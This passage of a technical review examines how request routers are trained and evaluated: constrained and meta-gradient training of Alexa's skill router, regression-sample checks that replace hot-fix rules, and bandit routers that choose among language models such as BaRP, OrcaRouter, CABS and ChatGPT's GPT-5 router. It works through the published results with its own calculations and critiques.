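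An ordinary Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for such problems, can fall again because its updates depend on how far the model is inside the limit. In a classification test by Ramirez and colleagues, it reached the target at 15 of 20 step sizes. They also note that when a multiplier never stops growing, the model often cannot meet the limit. Continued growth is a less useful warning in the minimax method, where a few persistently difficult requests can also cause it.

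Small domains have the opposite problem, because their violations barely affect the average. Kachuee and Lee's longest runs had about 34,000 steps. At the same step size, a separate weight for a domain with 0.1% of the traffic and an average violation of 0.02 within that domain would grow from 1 to only about 1.07 over such a run.

### The meta-gradient method

Kachuee and Lee's own method tests the penalty weights before using them. A similar idea appears in Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, where a team at DeepMind used held-back data to tune how quickly a penalty weight changes. Each training step for the router works as follows:

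1. Make a temporary copy of the policy.
2. Update the copy on one batch of requests, using the current penalty weights.
3. Measure how badly the updated copy breaks the limits on a second batch.
4. Calculate how slightly different weights would have changed that result, and adjust the weights accordingly.
5. Discard the copy and update the real policy on the first batch, using the new weights.

The score in the third step is the average over the second batch of

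(1 − λ) · L + λ · [max(0, minₖ − R(x)) + max(0, R(x) − maxₖ)] / pₖ,

where L is the IPS loss and pₖ is domain k's share of all requests. (The preprint's formula omits the second λ.) Kachuee and Lee set λ to 1, so the score depends only on violations. Reward still affects the policy through the loss in steps 2 and 5.

Dividing by pₖ weights all domains equally, regardless of their traffic. Suppose music has 30% of the traffic and an average violation of 0.01, while notifications have 1% of the traffic and an average violation of 0.10. In a plain average, music contributes 0.003 and notifications 0.001, so music appears to be the bigger problem. After the division, they contribute 0.01 and 0.10.

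The fourth step gives this method something that the minimax method lacks, a way to lower a weight. If the trial update uses ordinary gradient descent with step size η, the slope of the score with respect to uₖ is

−η · exp(uₖ) · (gₖ · h).

Here gₖ is the gradient of domain k's violations on the first batch, and h is the gradient of the score on the second batch after the trial update. The weight rises if the two gradients point in similar directions, because a stronger penalty would have reduced the violations on the second batch, and falls if they point in opposite directions.

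A penalty weight might need to fall because the policy has overshot. Suppose the current router gives music a probability of 0.90, the new policy gives it 0.88, and the limit for the request is 99%. A moderate penalty moves the new policy to 0.895, which is close enough. An excessive penalty moves it to 0.93, which breaks the limit because the probability is now too high. The meta-gradient method can then lower the weight, whereas the minimax method raises it because the limit is still violated.

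In Kachuee and Lee's experiment, the weight stayed low at first, rose quickly and later fell. They explain the fall by saying that a higher reward becomes preferable once violations have decreased. This is hard to reconcile with λ = 1, where the score doesn't include reward. If they used that setting here, overshooting seems more likely.

### Results on logged data

Kachuee and Lee compared the methods on about 40 million logged requests from 27 domains of unequal size. They used 85% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 5% for testing, and averaged the results over four runs. The table shows how much each method reduced the number of violations compared with plain IPS training, which ignores the limits. In the last column, each group of requests counts equally, whatever its size.

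| Limits | Method | Estimated reward | Reduction in violations, by request | Reduction in violations, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain IPS | 89.45 | – | – |
| Global | Constant weight | 88.95 | 63.67% | 63.67% |
| Global | Minimax | 88.91 | 63.28% | 63.28% |
| Global | Meta-gradient | 88.94 | 75.91% | 75.91% |
| Critical | Constant weight | 88.94 | 69.29% | 50.13% |
| Critical | Minimax | 88.93 | 62.51% | 37.88% |
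| Critical | Meta-gradient | 88.94 | 79.69% | 60.63% |
| Explore | Constant weight | 88.36 | 65.24% | 28.37% |
| Explore | Minimax | 88.11 | 81.50% | 61.51% |
| Explore | Meta-gradient | 88.41 | 89.95% | 78.23% |

The meta-gradient method had the fewest violations every time, and its reward was almost as high as that of the other two constrained methods. This result is convincing because the researchers tuned the other two methods for each set of limits but used the same setting for the meta-gradient method throughout.

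On the global set, the estimated reward falls from 89.45 to 88.94, while violations fall by 75.91%. Amazon published only relative figures for violations, so it is unclear how many remain. For example, if plain IPS broke the limit on 8% of requests, the new policy would still break it on about 2%.

How much the limits lower performance is also uncertain. In the earlier hybrid test, offline estimates were about one point higher than the live results, an error twice as large as the 0.51-point difference between the two policies here. The error would cancel out if it were the same for both policies, but nobody tested the unrestricted policy on live users. The paper also gives no offline estimate for the current router, so it is unclear from the offline results whether 88.94 is an improvement.

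The explore set lowers reward by about another half a point, probably because the router has to change how it handles music and knowledge requests. A violation on this set can also mean that the router changed too little. Plain IPS tends to stay close to the current router, so it probably broke the upper limits often. Much of the 89.95% reduction may therefore come from more exploration rather than more caution. The main reason to accept the lower reward is that the resulting logs might train a better router later, but Kachuee and Lee did not test this.

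Small domains may get less protection than the equal weighting suggests. On the global set, the two measures of violations are identical to two decimal places for all three methods. That would be very unlikely if each of the 27 domains, which differ in size, counted as its own group. Most likely, each line in the list of limits counted as one group, and the global list has only one line. On the critical set, 24 domains would then share a group, and the equal weighting would do little to protect a small domain among them.

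### Results with live users

Amazon then tested the meta-gradient model and the hybrid router on live users in separate one-week phases. Each phase had about 3 million customers on the new policy and 3 million on the production router. Both new policies learned from the same logs, used the same network design and had a replication target of 99%.

| Policy | Reward compared with its own control | Replication rate |
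|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | −0.01% (p > 0.05) | 98.13% |
| Meta-gradient | +0.19% (p < 0.05) | 99.11% |

The meta-gradient policy also had 38.05% fewer violations than the hybrid. It changed fewer than half as many choices, but it was the only one of the two whose reward rose significantly. This fits the objection that a random switch wastes much of the allowed change. If the reward were the share of satisfied requests, a gain of 0.19% from changing 0.89% of choices would mean each change raised the chance of satisfaction by about 20 percentage points on average. An effect that large is plausible if the model mostly changed choices for requests that were going badly.

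The comparison would be stronger if both policies had run in the same week. Each had its own control group, so a general rise or fall in satisfaction cancels out. But a new policy's benefit can still vary from week to week, for example if one week includes a holiday with unusual requests.

A significant result for only one of the two policies also does not prove that they differ. If the p-value for the 0.19% gain were just under 0.05 and both tests were equally precise, the p-value for the difference between the policies would be about 0.14. If the first p-value were 0.001, the second would be about 0.01. Kachuee and Lee do not publish the exact p-values.

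The live test used the global set, so the published results don't include a live test of separate limits for each domain. They support training with a limit rather than random switching, but not the choice of 90% to 97% for music. Kachuee and Lee report that Amazon deployed the method in production, but they don't give the limits it used. Ahuja and colleagues at Amazon later used domain-based limits to choose the best version of a model during training.

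### Who sets the limits, and what they miss

Kachuee and Lee acknowledge that their method relies on experts to divide up the traffic and choose the limits, and that the divisions are arbitrary. They do not explain why the knowledge domain should change by at least 5% and the music domain by at least 3%. Calian and colleagues warn that product managers' thresholds are often inaccurate and sometimes impossible to meet. A company could start with cautious limits and loosen them where live results are good, but that takes several updates for each domain.

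The constrained methods also needed two to three times as much computation for training. Most of the extra computation probably comes from the trial updates and the second batch, since Ramirez and colleagues measured only about 2% to 5% overhead for an ordinary Lagrangian method. Even so, one constrained run can take less computation than a search over settings, such as Kachuee and Lee's minimax search, which covered nine combinations.

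As with the hybrid router, one phrase can start failing every time while the figures for its whole domain hardly change. The penalty applies to each request, but training could still result in a violation if the estimated gain were high enough.

Updates to language models cause similar damage. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In one coding test, the old models solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each update broke between 10 and 17 of those solutions. They looked for signs, such as low confidence, that could predict these failures. No single sign worked best for every task and update, but some were useful enough for a prototype that sent risky requests back to the old model. A voice assistant could try the same, but it would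 have to keep the old router running, the kind of upkeep Kachuee and Lee wanted to avoid.

The replication rate also counts corrected mistakes and new mistakes alike. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) distinguishes negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, from positive flips, where it corrects an old mistake. Amazon's checks before release already measured replication separately for satisfied and dissatisfied users, but the training penalty does not make this distinction. It could be improved by penalising changes only where the logged user was satisfied. The router could then correct known failures without penalty, though the penalty would still discourage changes to any failure that the satisfaction model had mistaken for a success.

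### Slow repairs

If a domain works badly, a strict limit keeps it that way for longer. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an average replication rate R in the domain,

V(π) ≤ V(μ) + (1 − R),

where V is a policy's average reward. The new policy can beat the current one by no more than the share of probability it moves. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related bound for systems that take a series of actions. They point out that the learned policy can remain far from the best one even when the log contains the best behaviour.

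Suppose the router satisfies 40% of users in some domain, and a policy learned from the log could satisfy 80%. With a replication rate of 99%, one update can raise satisfaction to at most 41%. Reaching 80% takes at least 40 updates, or about nine months of weekly releases. With a replication rate of 90%, it could take as few as four updates.

Engineers can speed up a repair by lowering the domain's minimum, but this gives the router more freedom with every request in the domain, including those it already handles well. They also have to know that something is wrong, and if the satisfaction model scores a bad answer as a good one, they will not see the problem in the domain's average reward. The first sign may be a user's complaint.

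## Amazon Alexa: learning from failures that users reported

Ahuja and colleagues describe an Amazon system that stores the requests from each failure users report, replays them on every new version of the router, and adds them to the router's training data. In the meantime, a hand-written rule called a hot-fix protects users. The aim is to train the router until it no longer needs the rule.

### Why other checks miss these failures

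The reported failures typically affect a narrow but important part of traffic, so guard-rails on average metrics and domain limits can miss them. The reward is also not very reliable for this traffic, so satisfaction estimates can miss them too.

Amazon withheld the details of its incidents, so this example is invented. The request "Start my bedtime story" has always opened an audiobook, but after an update it plays sleep sounds. The assistant gets 6 million requests a day, 400 of them with this phrase. Even if all 400 users went from satisfied to dissatisfied, average satisfaction would fall by less than 0.007 percentage points. If the books domain gets 100,000 requests a day, its replication rate would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. The satisfaction model might count the mistake as a success if users let the sounds play.

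Another Amazon team, Wu, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), tried to protect rare requests by generating artificial training examples. *Data Augmentation for Improving Tail-traffic Robustness in Skill-routing for Dialogue Systems* reports improved accuracy on 51 of 63 intents that had fewer than 10,000 requests each. Accuracy meant agreement with the logged choice, so the method would help a router keep that choice for a rare request whether it was good or bad.

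It is also hard to predict which requests an update will break. Sheng and Lu found that the questions a new language model gets wrong after its predecessor got them right are not simply the ones that were hardest for the predecessor. In one of their examples, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one chose the howler monkey.

Users sometimes notice problems before tests detect them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding tool to three changes, each affecting a different slice of traffic. At first, neither internal use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. One change, an instruction to keep replies short, had shown no sign of harm in weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop.

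### From a complaint to a rule

At Amazon, a report arrives with a handful of requests that reproduce the failure, called regression samples. It usually also includes progression samples, which show what the assistant should do. For the bedtime story, the engineers might store these:

| Request | Skill | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "start my bedtime story" | Sleep sounds | Regression (wrong) |
| "start my bedtime story" | Audiobooks | Progression (desired) |
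| "start my bedtime sounds" | Sleep sounds | Progression (desired) |

They also record a description, the severity, the date and whether the sample is still active.

Retraining takes time, so the engineers first write a rule. They make it broad to catch every affected request. For example, if a request contains "bedtime" and the router picks sleep sounds, the rule opens an audiobook instead. This fixes the complaint at once, but it breaks "start my bedtime sounds", which used to work.

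Hot-fixes in ordinary software have similar weaknesses. Hanna, Zamorano López and colleagues (2026), in *Hot Fixing in the Wild*, found that they tend to get fewer reviewers than routine bug fixes and less often include changes to tests. (The evidence is rough, because small language models picked out the hot-fixes and human reviewers often disagreed with them.)

A rule can also stop working when the router changes. If the next version sends the bedtime story request to a meditation skill, the rule does not apply, because it only covers sleep sounds, and the user still gets a wrong answer. That version would pass the regression sample, since it no longer picks sleep sounds, but fail the first progression sample, so the engineers need both types of sample.

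### The check on every new version

Before each release, the system replays the stored samples on the new router. A progression sample passes if the router's most likely choice is the desired one. A regression sample fails if the most likely choice is the old mistake.

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) had already proposed measuring negative flips, correct answers that become wrong after an update, on a test set that could consist of critical use cases. Amazon's test set instead starts from requests the live router got wrong.

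A failed sample matters less if a rule will intercept the router's choice anyway. The system therefore also calculates the sample's eligibility, the probability that the router's choice will reach the user:

Q(x) = Σₐ G(a) · π(a|x),

where G(a) is 1 if the rules leave choice a alone and 0 if they replace it.

The danger is that the router makes a wrong choice and no rule catches it. If F is the probability of a wrong choice, the probability of both events is at least F + Q − 1 and at most the smaller of F and Q. The paper's sample report has two entries:

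| Sample | Result | Wrong choice (F) | Reaches the user (Q) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | Fail, 99% certain | 99% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Regression | Pass, 93% certain | 7% | 99% | 6% | 7% |

(These figures take certainty from the probability of the stored choice. The paper's printed formula uses the router's top choice instead, which could not give 99% for the failed sample unless the top choice had a probability of only 1%.)

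The sample that passed is the greater risk. Passing only means that the router's top choice is acceptable, but the router still makes the old mistake 7% of the time. With a 5% threshold, the check would accept the failed sample and block the release because of the one that passed. Ahuja and colleagues do not publish their threshold.

They compare the lower bound with the threshold to avoid blocking releases unnecessarily. When a sample breaches the threshold, a person has to adjust the rule until the check passes. With 50 samples and an independent 2% chance of a false alarm on each, 64% of releases would need attention. But every sample represents a failure that users have already suffered, which is a reason to be strict.

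In the paper's example the choice hardly matters, since the bounds are 4% and 5%. The lower bound is also often exact. For a progression sample, it is exact whenever the rule does not replace the desired choice. Suppose the new router gives audiobooks a probability of 1%, sleep sounds 95% and meditation 4%, and the rule replaces only sleep sounds. Then 5% of all the router's choices reach the user, made up of the 1% that are correct (audiobooks) and the 4% that are wrong (meditation).

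It fails badly if a faulty rule does the opposite. If the router splits requests evenly between audiobooks and meditation, and the rule intercepts only the audiobook choices, F and Q are both 50%. The lower bound is then zero, so the system skips the check even though half of all requests go wrong.

Such a rule should be rare, but the team did not need a bound. The eligibility formula already determines which choices the rules would replace, so summing π(a|x) over only the wrong choices that the rules would not replace would give the exact probability, with no extra data.

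### Retraining the router

The check keeps old failures from returning, but it does so by adding and widening rules. Each rule also takes requests away from the router, which then gets less chance to learn from them. Ahuja and colleagues therefore train the router on the stored samples as well as on the ordinary log:

L = 0.8 · L_log + 0.2 · L_stored.

Both parts use the usual IPS loss, −r · π(a|x)/μ(a|x). In the second part, every progression sample gets the highest reward and every regression sample the lowest, whatever score the satisfaction model gave them. This counters the unreliable reward, because if the satisfaction model counted the sleep sounds as a success, the stored sample now contradicts it.

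The effect of regression samples on the router depends on the reward scale. If the lowest reward is −1, the loss falls as the router becomes less likely to repeat the old mistake. If the lowest reward is 0, the loss is 0 whatever the router does, so the router learns nothing from the sample. The paper does not give the scale, but if it ran from 0 to 1, the router must have learned only from the progression samples.

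A network could memorise a few dozen requests, so the team added random noise to its internal representation of each candidate. For every 1,000 logged requests, training included five stored samples with 20 noisy copies of each. The copies train the router to treat similar requests the same way, so a correction to "start my bedtime story" might also cover "begin the bedtime story". Without noise, the corrections carried over poorly to samples held back from training.

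The training log held about 67.5 million requests and the stored training set only about 33 samples, so at these settings each stored sample counts roughly 500,000 times as much as an ordinary request. That much weight is probably necessary to correct a rare phrase, but it makes a mislabelled sample dangerous.

### What the results establish

The experiment used about 50 samples from 10 to 15 reported defects, two-thirds for training and one-third held out. Retraining corrected 70% of the training samples that the ordinary router had failed on (71.42% of the regression samples and 66.6% of the progression samples). The retrained router handled all the held-out samples correctly. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that about 70% of the corresponding hot-fixes could be removed.

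These percentages probably come from very few cases, since they match 5 out of 7 regression samples and 2 out of 3 progression samples, or 7 out of 10 overall. With so few samples, a 95% confidence interval for the true overall rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Generalizing from samples to rules adds more uncertainty, because engineers can safely remove a rule only if the router handles every request that the rule protects. The paper does not report how many rules Amazon removed.

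The perfect held-out score is weak evidence because it comes from only about 16 samples. If those samples were independent, the score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%. The ordinary router probably already handled some of them correctly. If it failed on them at the same rate as on the training samples, retraining corrected only about five, and five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

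The held-out samples also came from the same incidents as the training samples. They are a useful test of whether a correction carries over to other requests affected by a known defect, but they provide no evidence about unreported defects. The team seems to have looked at these samples while choosing how much noise to add, so the score may be somewhat optimistic.

The evidence on side effects is stronger for traffic as a whole. In offline tests, the replication rate was 98.31% with and without the stored samples, and estimated reward was 89.56 with them and 89.55 without. In a live A/B test, the retrained router earned a reward of 87.80 and the ordinary one earned 87.81 (p = 0.4). These results imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.03 to +0.01 points, so a large overall decline in reward is very unlikely.

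New narrow failures, of the kind that made the stored samples necessary, could still have occurred without being detectable in the average reward. The bedtime-story failure would lower the average by less than 0.007 points, and four failures of that size would fit within the interval. The published live results include only this average, so it is unclear how often the corrections worked for the users who had been affected.

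### When the examples grow old

After deploying the system, Amazon found it hard to decide when to retire samples. If the audiobook skill shuts down, for example, the desired choice for "start my bedtime story" no longer exists. Every future router then fails that sample, and engineers have to keep adjusting a rule that no longer protects anything. An outdated regression sample can do more damage if the sleep-sounds skill adds bedtime stories and users come to prefer it. Training would then keep pushing the router away from the better choice, and the sample would count as much as half a million ordinary requests.

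Some of this upkeep would be easy to automate. The system could regularly check whether each sample's desired skill is still available and flag the sample if it isn't. Changes in what users want are harder to detect, especially where the reward is unreliable, so someone has to review the samples. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that experts also have to decide which samples to add, which is costly and not always reliable.

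Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a similar approach for language-model agents, starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It advises giving the collection a clear owner and testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it should not, as the two bedtime requests do. It also warns that user feedback is sparse and skews towards severe problems. A collection built from complaints will therefore miss failures that users tolerate without reporting.

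The engineers behind Alexa+ tried to correct failures by adding examples to the language model's prompt. In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, Luu Tran said that accuracy fell as they added more. The prompt became overloaded, and an example that fixed one bug could contradict an example for another, so the engineers ended up removing many of the examples. Using the examples only as tests would have avoided overloading the prompt, but the team would still have needed another way to fix each bug.

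## Choosing among language models: bandit routers and ChatGPT

Alexa+ chooses both a language model and an "expert", such as the calendar, for each request. Choosing an expert is much like skill routing, but choosing a model is a different problem because several models can usually attempt the same request, and they differ mainly in quality, speed and price. Amazon does not appear to have published how it trains its model router, but researchers elsewhere have treated the same choice as a contextual bandit problem.

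### A price on every action

The prompt is the context and each available language model is an action. The main change is in the reward. If satisfaction were all that counted, the strongest model would win on most requests, even where a much cheaper one does almost as well. Designers therefore start with a score for the quality of the answer and subtract the cost of the call, and sometimes the delay:

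reward = w_q · quality − w_c · cost − w_d · delay.

The weights given to quality and cost can change which model has the higher reward. Suppose the reward is weighted quality minus weighted cost. A strong model has a quality of 0.9 and a cost of 0.6, both on a scale from 0 to 1, while a cheap model has a quality of 0.7 and a cost of 0.05. If quality has a weight of 0.8 and cost 0.2, the reward is 0.60 for the strong model and 0.55 for the cheap one. If both weights are 0.5, the reward is 0.15 for the strong model and 0.325 for the cheap one.

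Alternatives are also easier to test, because a company can send one prompt to ten models and compare the answers without showing them to anyone. A voice assistant can't play both an album and a film to find out which one the user wanted. Public benchmarks hold such comparisons for thousands of prompts, with a score and a price for every model, so researchers can build a router without live users. But a benchmark score measures whether an answer is correct, not whether it satisfied the user.

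### BaRP: one router for many preferences

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents BaRP, a router whose operator can set the weights on quality and cost separately for each request. It ignores delay. A neural network reads the prompt and the two weights, then gives each model a probability of being chosen. The weights vary at random from prompt to prompt during training, so a single network learns to handle every preference.

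The training data came from RouterBench, a public benchmark, and from question-answering datasets. The 11 candidate models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and a small model from Mistral. The logs contained scores for every model, but Wei and colleagues hid most of them to imitate a live system. For each prompt, BaRP sampled one model according to its probabilities and received only that model's score and price. Training made the choice more likely if the resulting reward was above the average for the current batch of 32 prompts, and less likely if it was below.

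To keep BaRP exploring, training adds a bonus for uncertainty:

0.05 · H(π), where H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|x) · ln π(a|x).

With 11 models, the bonus is about 0.12 if all are equally likely to be chosen and zero if one has probability 1. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus gives each model a probability proportional to exp(reward/0.05). If the router had only the strong and cheap models above, it would still send about 3% of requests to the strong one under equal weights. Under the 0.8 and 0.2 weights, where the rewards are closer, it would send about 27% to the cheap one.

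After training, BaRP always picks the model with the highest probability. This spares users random choices, but the router's logs contain no evidence about what another model would have done with the same prompt and weights. Comcast's deterministic logs had the same weakness.

The table compares BaRP with two fixed choices and with two routers, RouterDC and GraphRouter, that learned from every model's score on every prompt. The familiar tasks are ones BaRP trained on, but the questions are new.

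| Method | Score on five familiar tasks | Score on three new tasks | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the small Mistral model | 34.54% | 29.14% | $0.05 |
| Always GPT-4 | 70.87% | 64.50% | $3.29 |
| RouterDC | 63.68% | 44.55% | $0.79 |
| GraphRouter | 65.42% | 52.45% | $0.94 |
| BaRP | 73.57% | 66.08% | $0.47 |

BaRP beat GPT-4 at a seventh of the price, but its lead comes entirely from two question-answering datasets, Natural Questions (43.0% against 29.2%) and HotpotQA (46.3% against 40.9%). On the other six tasks, it averaged about 0.2 points lower than GPT-4.

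Much of the saving probably came from tasks other than MMLU, a collection of exam questions. On MMLU, BaRP scored 81.1%, GPT-4 scored 81.2% and the next best model scored 65.9%. To match GPT-4 there, a router has to send GPT-4 most of the questions, which saves little, or predict very accurately which ones a cheaper model will get right.

The routers with more information did worse, which is also odd. On Winogrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, GraphRouter scored 46.8%, while the small Mistral model alone scored 52.4%. This suggests GraphRouter was poorly fitted to these data, so the comparison is weak evidence that bandit feedback has any advantage.

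BaRP also got more feedback on each prompt in training than a live system could. Training went through the prompts 100 times and sampled a model for each prompt on every pass. A model with a 3% chance of being picked on each pass has a 95% chance of being tried at least once on a given prompt. BaRP could therefore receive several models' scores for the same question, whereas a live user usually asks once and gets one answer.

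Wei and colleagues also ran three standard bandit algorithms on the same inputs. BaRP's training method averaged 74.3%, compared with 65.6% for epsilon-greedy, 64.3% for Thompson sampling and 61.7% for LinUCB, which picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to the linear models in the standard algorithms. But BaRP still scored 74.0% with a linear final layer, so something else about the training is a more likely cause.

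### OrcaRouter: a warm-up before the bandit

Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, describe a router that the company Continuum AI designed for production. Its default reward is

reward = quality − 0.4 · cost − 0.3 · delay − penalties,

where cost and delay are shares of a fixed maximum. The penalties are 0.5 if the provider refuses a call because of a rate limit and 0.3 if the answer has the wrong format. A model at the maximum cost therefore has to score 0.4 higher than a free one to earn the same reward. In the published experiments, however, Bao and colleagues calculated rewards from quality and price, and treated delay and penalties as zero unless they had measured them. The results are therefore little guide to how well the router handles delay.

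OrcaRouter explores with LinUCB. For each model a, it calculates

score(a) = xᵀθₐ + α · √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

and picks the highest. Here x is a list of 424 features of the prompt. Forty are hand-designed, such as its length, and the rest come from a small language model that encodes its meaning. The weights θₐ predict model a's reward, and the matrix Aₐ summarises the prompts for which the router has seen its results. The square root is large for unfamiliar prompts, so it works as a bonus for trying a model where evidence is thin. With α = 1, a model with a predicted reward of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.2 beats one with 0.6 and 0.05.

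This rule is deterministic, so the chosen model has a propensity of 1 and every other model has 0. The logs would therefore be poorly suited to inverse propensity scoring.

Bao and colleagues trained the router in two stages. They first ran all ten candidates, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-chat, on a set of their own prompts and fitted the router's weights for each model to the complete results. They then replayed prompts from RouterBench and revealed only the reward of the model the router chose. They had run all ten models on 5,000 of these prompts, after removing 1,135 that closely resembled the test questions. For the final test, they froze the router, switched off the bonus and used 8,400 prompts from RouterArena, another public benchmark.

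RouterArena's score combines accuracy and price. The next table shows how several strategies did with the same ten models.

| Strategy | Rewards seen in training | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Always DeepSeek-chat | – | 70.31 |
| LinUCB from scratch | Chosen model only | 69.81 |
| Thompson sampling from scratch | Chosen model only | 70.00 |
| Epsilon-greedy from scratch | Chosen model only | 70.71 |
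| Each model in turn, then LinUCB | Chosen model only | 70.74 |
| OrcaRouter as submitted | All models, then chosen model only | 72.08 |
| Best fit to the test prompts themselves | All models | 74.05 |
| Perfect choice for every prompt | – | 80.72 |

OrcaRouter ranked second on the public leaderboard in May 2026. It answered 75.54% of prompts correctly at $1.00 per 1,000, compared with 70.27% at $0.10 for DeepSeek-chat alone. On a million similar prompts, that would mean about 53,000 more correct answers for an extra $900. This seems a good trade for many uses, although the price is ten times higher.

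Bandit learning from scratch hardly helped, and two of the four versions did slightly worse than always choosing DeepSeek-chat. One likely reason is limited data, since 5,000 prompts shared evenly among ten models give each model about 500 examples for fitting 424 weights. The warm-up therefore looks valuable, but Bao and colleagues do not report the router's score after the warm-up alone, so it is unclear whether the bandit stage added anything.

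OrcaRouter can also keep learning after deployment, with the exploration bonus switched on. Bao and colleagues warn that this may add variance. The risk is greatest if an operator adds a model without a warm-up. Suppose a trusted model reliably earns a reward of 0.7 on some type of prompt. A new model would earn 0.5, but it starts with a predicted reward of 0 and a bonus of 1. If the prompts are all alike, LinUCB sends the next 19 to the worse model before it returns to the trusted one. With many types of prompt, far more users would get the worse answers.

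Even the frozen router can be inconsistent. When Bao and colleagues paraphrased prompts, OrcaRouter switched to a different model 16.7% of the time, because the top scores were often nearly tied. They tried a rule that picks the model with the higher average reward in training when scores are within 0.02 of each other. This cut the switches to 2.4% but lowered the arena score by about 0.86 points. That trade-off seems worthwhile for a support bot, since customers who rephrase a question would notice an abrupt change in the kind of answer they get.

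### Predicting the rewards of unchosen models

In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) try to learn more from each request. After the chosen model answers, a separate network produces "surrogate rewards", which are predictions of the rewards that some of the other models would have earned. Models often share training data and designs, so one model's success can help predict another's.

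The paper compares two ways of using the predicted rewards. CABS-C corrects the predictions for estimated bias, then trains on them together with real rewards. CABS-D runs CABS-C alongside an ordinary bandit that trains only on real rewards, and gradually gives more influence to whichever performs better.

Their theory puts an upper bound on regret, the total reward lost. For an ordinary linear bandit, the bound grows with √K, where K is the number of models. If the router also gets m accurate predictions per request, the bound grows with √(K/(m + 1)). With four predictions, the bound is smaller by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. But CABS-C's bound has another term that grows with the noise in the predictions. CABS-D's bound is the lower of the two learners' bounds, apart from slowly growing factors.

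Sridhar and colleagues replayed three benchmarks, again without live users. They defined the reward as accuracy minus a multiple of the cost and kept it between 0 and 1. The table gives average rewards on RouterBench, using the linear version of each CABS method.

| Method | Cost matters little | Cost matters moderately | Cost matters a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.451 | 0.343 | 0.290 |
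| BaRP | 0.635 | 0.568 | 0.425 |
| LinUCB | 0.628 | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.651 | 0.573 | 0.538 |
| CABS-C | 0.635 | 0.531 | 0.496 |
| CABS-D | 0.675 | 0.582 | 0.547 |
| LinUCB with every model's real reward | 0.684 | 0.602 | 0.566 |

CABS-D closes 65% to 85% of the gap between ordinary LinUCB and the version that receives every reward. It also leads on the other two benchmarks, though on one of them, SPROUT, its average lead over the best competing online method is only 0.8%.

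Mixing predictions directly into the training data was riskier. CABS-C did worse than plain LinUCB in two of the three columns. On SPROUT, when cost mattered a lot, its neural-network version earned 0.401, barely more than random choice (0.386) and less than the neural version of CABS-D (0.588).

These results also weaken the case for BaRP's training method. Thompson sampling beat BaRP in seven of the nine comparisons across the three benchmarks, whereas Wei and colleagues had found BaRP about ten points ahead. One plausible reason for the difference is that Sridhar and colleagues measured rewards as the routers learned, while Wei and colleagues tested BaRP after 100 passes through the data.

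### Exploration without a limit

None of these three methods limits the harm to users during exploration. BaRP explored only on stored answers. OrcaRouter's operator can switch exploration off but cannot set it to allow only a small, controlled amount of harm. Subtracting cost and penalties from the reward does not limit harm either, because a high enough predicted quality can outweigh them.

CABS-D's guarantee covers only total regret. Losing 0.01 on each of 10,000 requests and losing 1 on each of 100 requests both add up to 100, but in the second case 100 people get a useless answer. The proof also assumes that the router gives every model at least a fixed minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, a model that often gets drug doses wrong still receives at least 1% of the questions about them. The minimum keeps every model supported in the logs, but it does the opposite of Amazon's limit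 on change in shopping.

A company could limit the total loss relative to a trusted baseline, as a conservative bandit does, or set a minimum replication rate for sensitive topics. It could also explore in the background by sending some prompts to every model and showing the user only the trusted model's answer. With ten models, doing this for 1% of requests would add nine calls to each of those requests, or 9% more calls overall.

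Background tests cannot measure users' reactions to answers they never see, so an automatic grader or a person has to judge quality. They are also unsafe if the model can take actions such as sending an email or placing an order. But for ordinary questions, they seem a much better way to try an unproven model than showing its answers to customers.

### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI deployed a router to a far larger audience when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. The router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included measured correctness, when users switched models and how often people preferred a response.

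OpenAI has not published the router's algorithm, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture among the undisclosed details. The router could be a contextual bandit, an ordinary classifier or something else. It is also unclear whether the router ever chose a model at random.

These signals have some of the same weaknesses as feedback in voice assistants. Switching to the reasoning model after a fast answer suggests that the answer was not good enough, as rephrasing a request does. But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that at launch only paying users had the menu for choosing a model, so free users probably provided much less of this evidence, even though the router chose for them too. Correctness is a useful signal for sums and code but is harder to measure for advice.

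The published list of signals includes neither delay nor cost, although it may be incomplete. A router that learns only from whether answers are correct and well liked could send a question to the slow model even when the user would prefer a decent answer immediately.

*Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users* reports that GPT-5's router malfunctioned on the first day of the launch, and that OpenAI later offered a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. According to Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, the company said it had fixed the routing bugs and raised usage limits.

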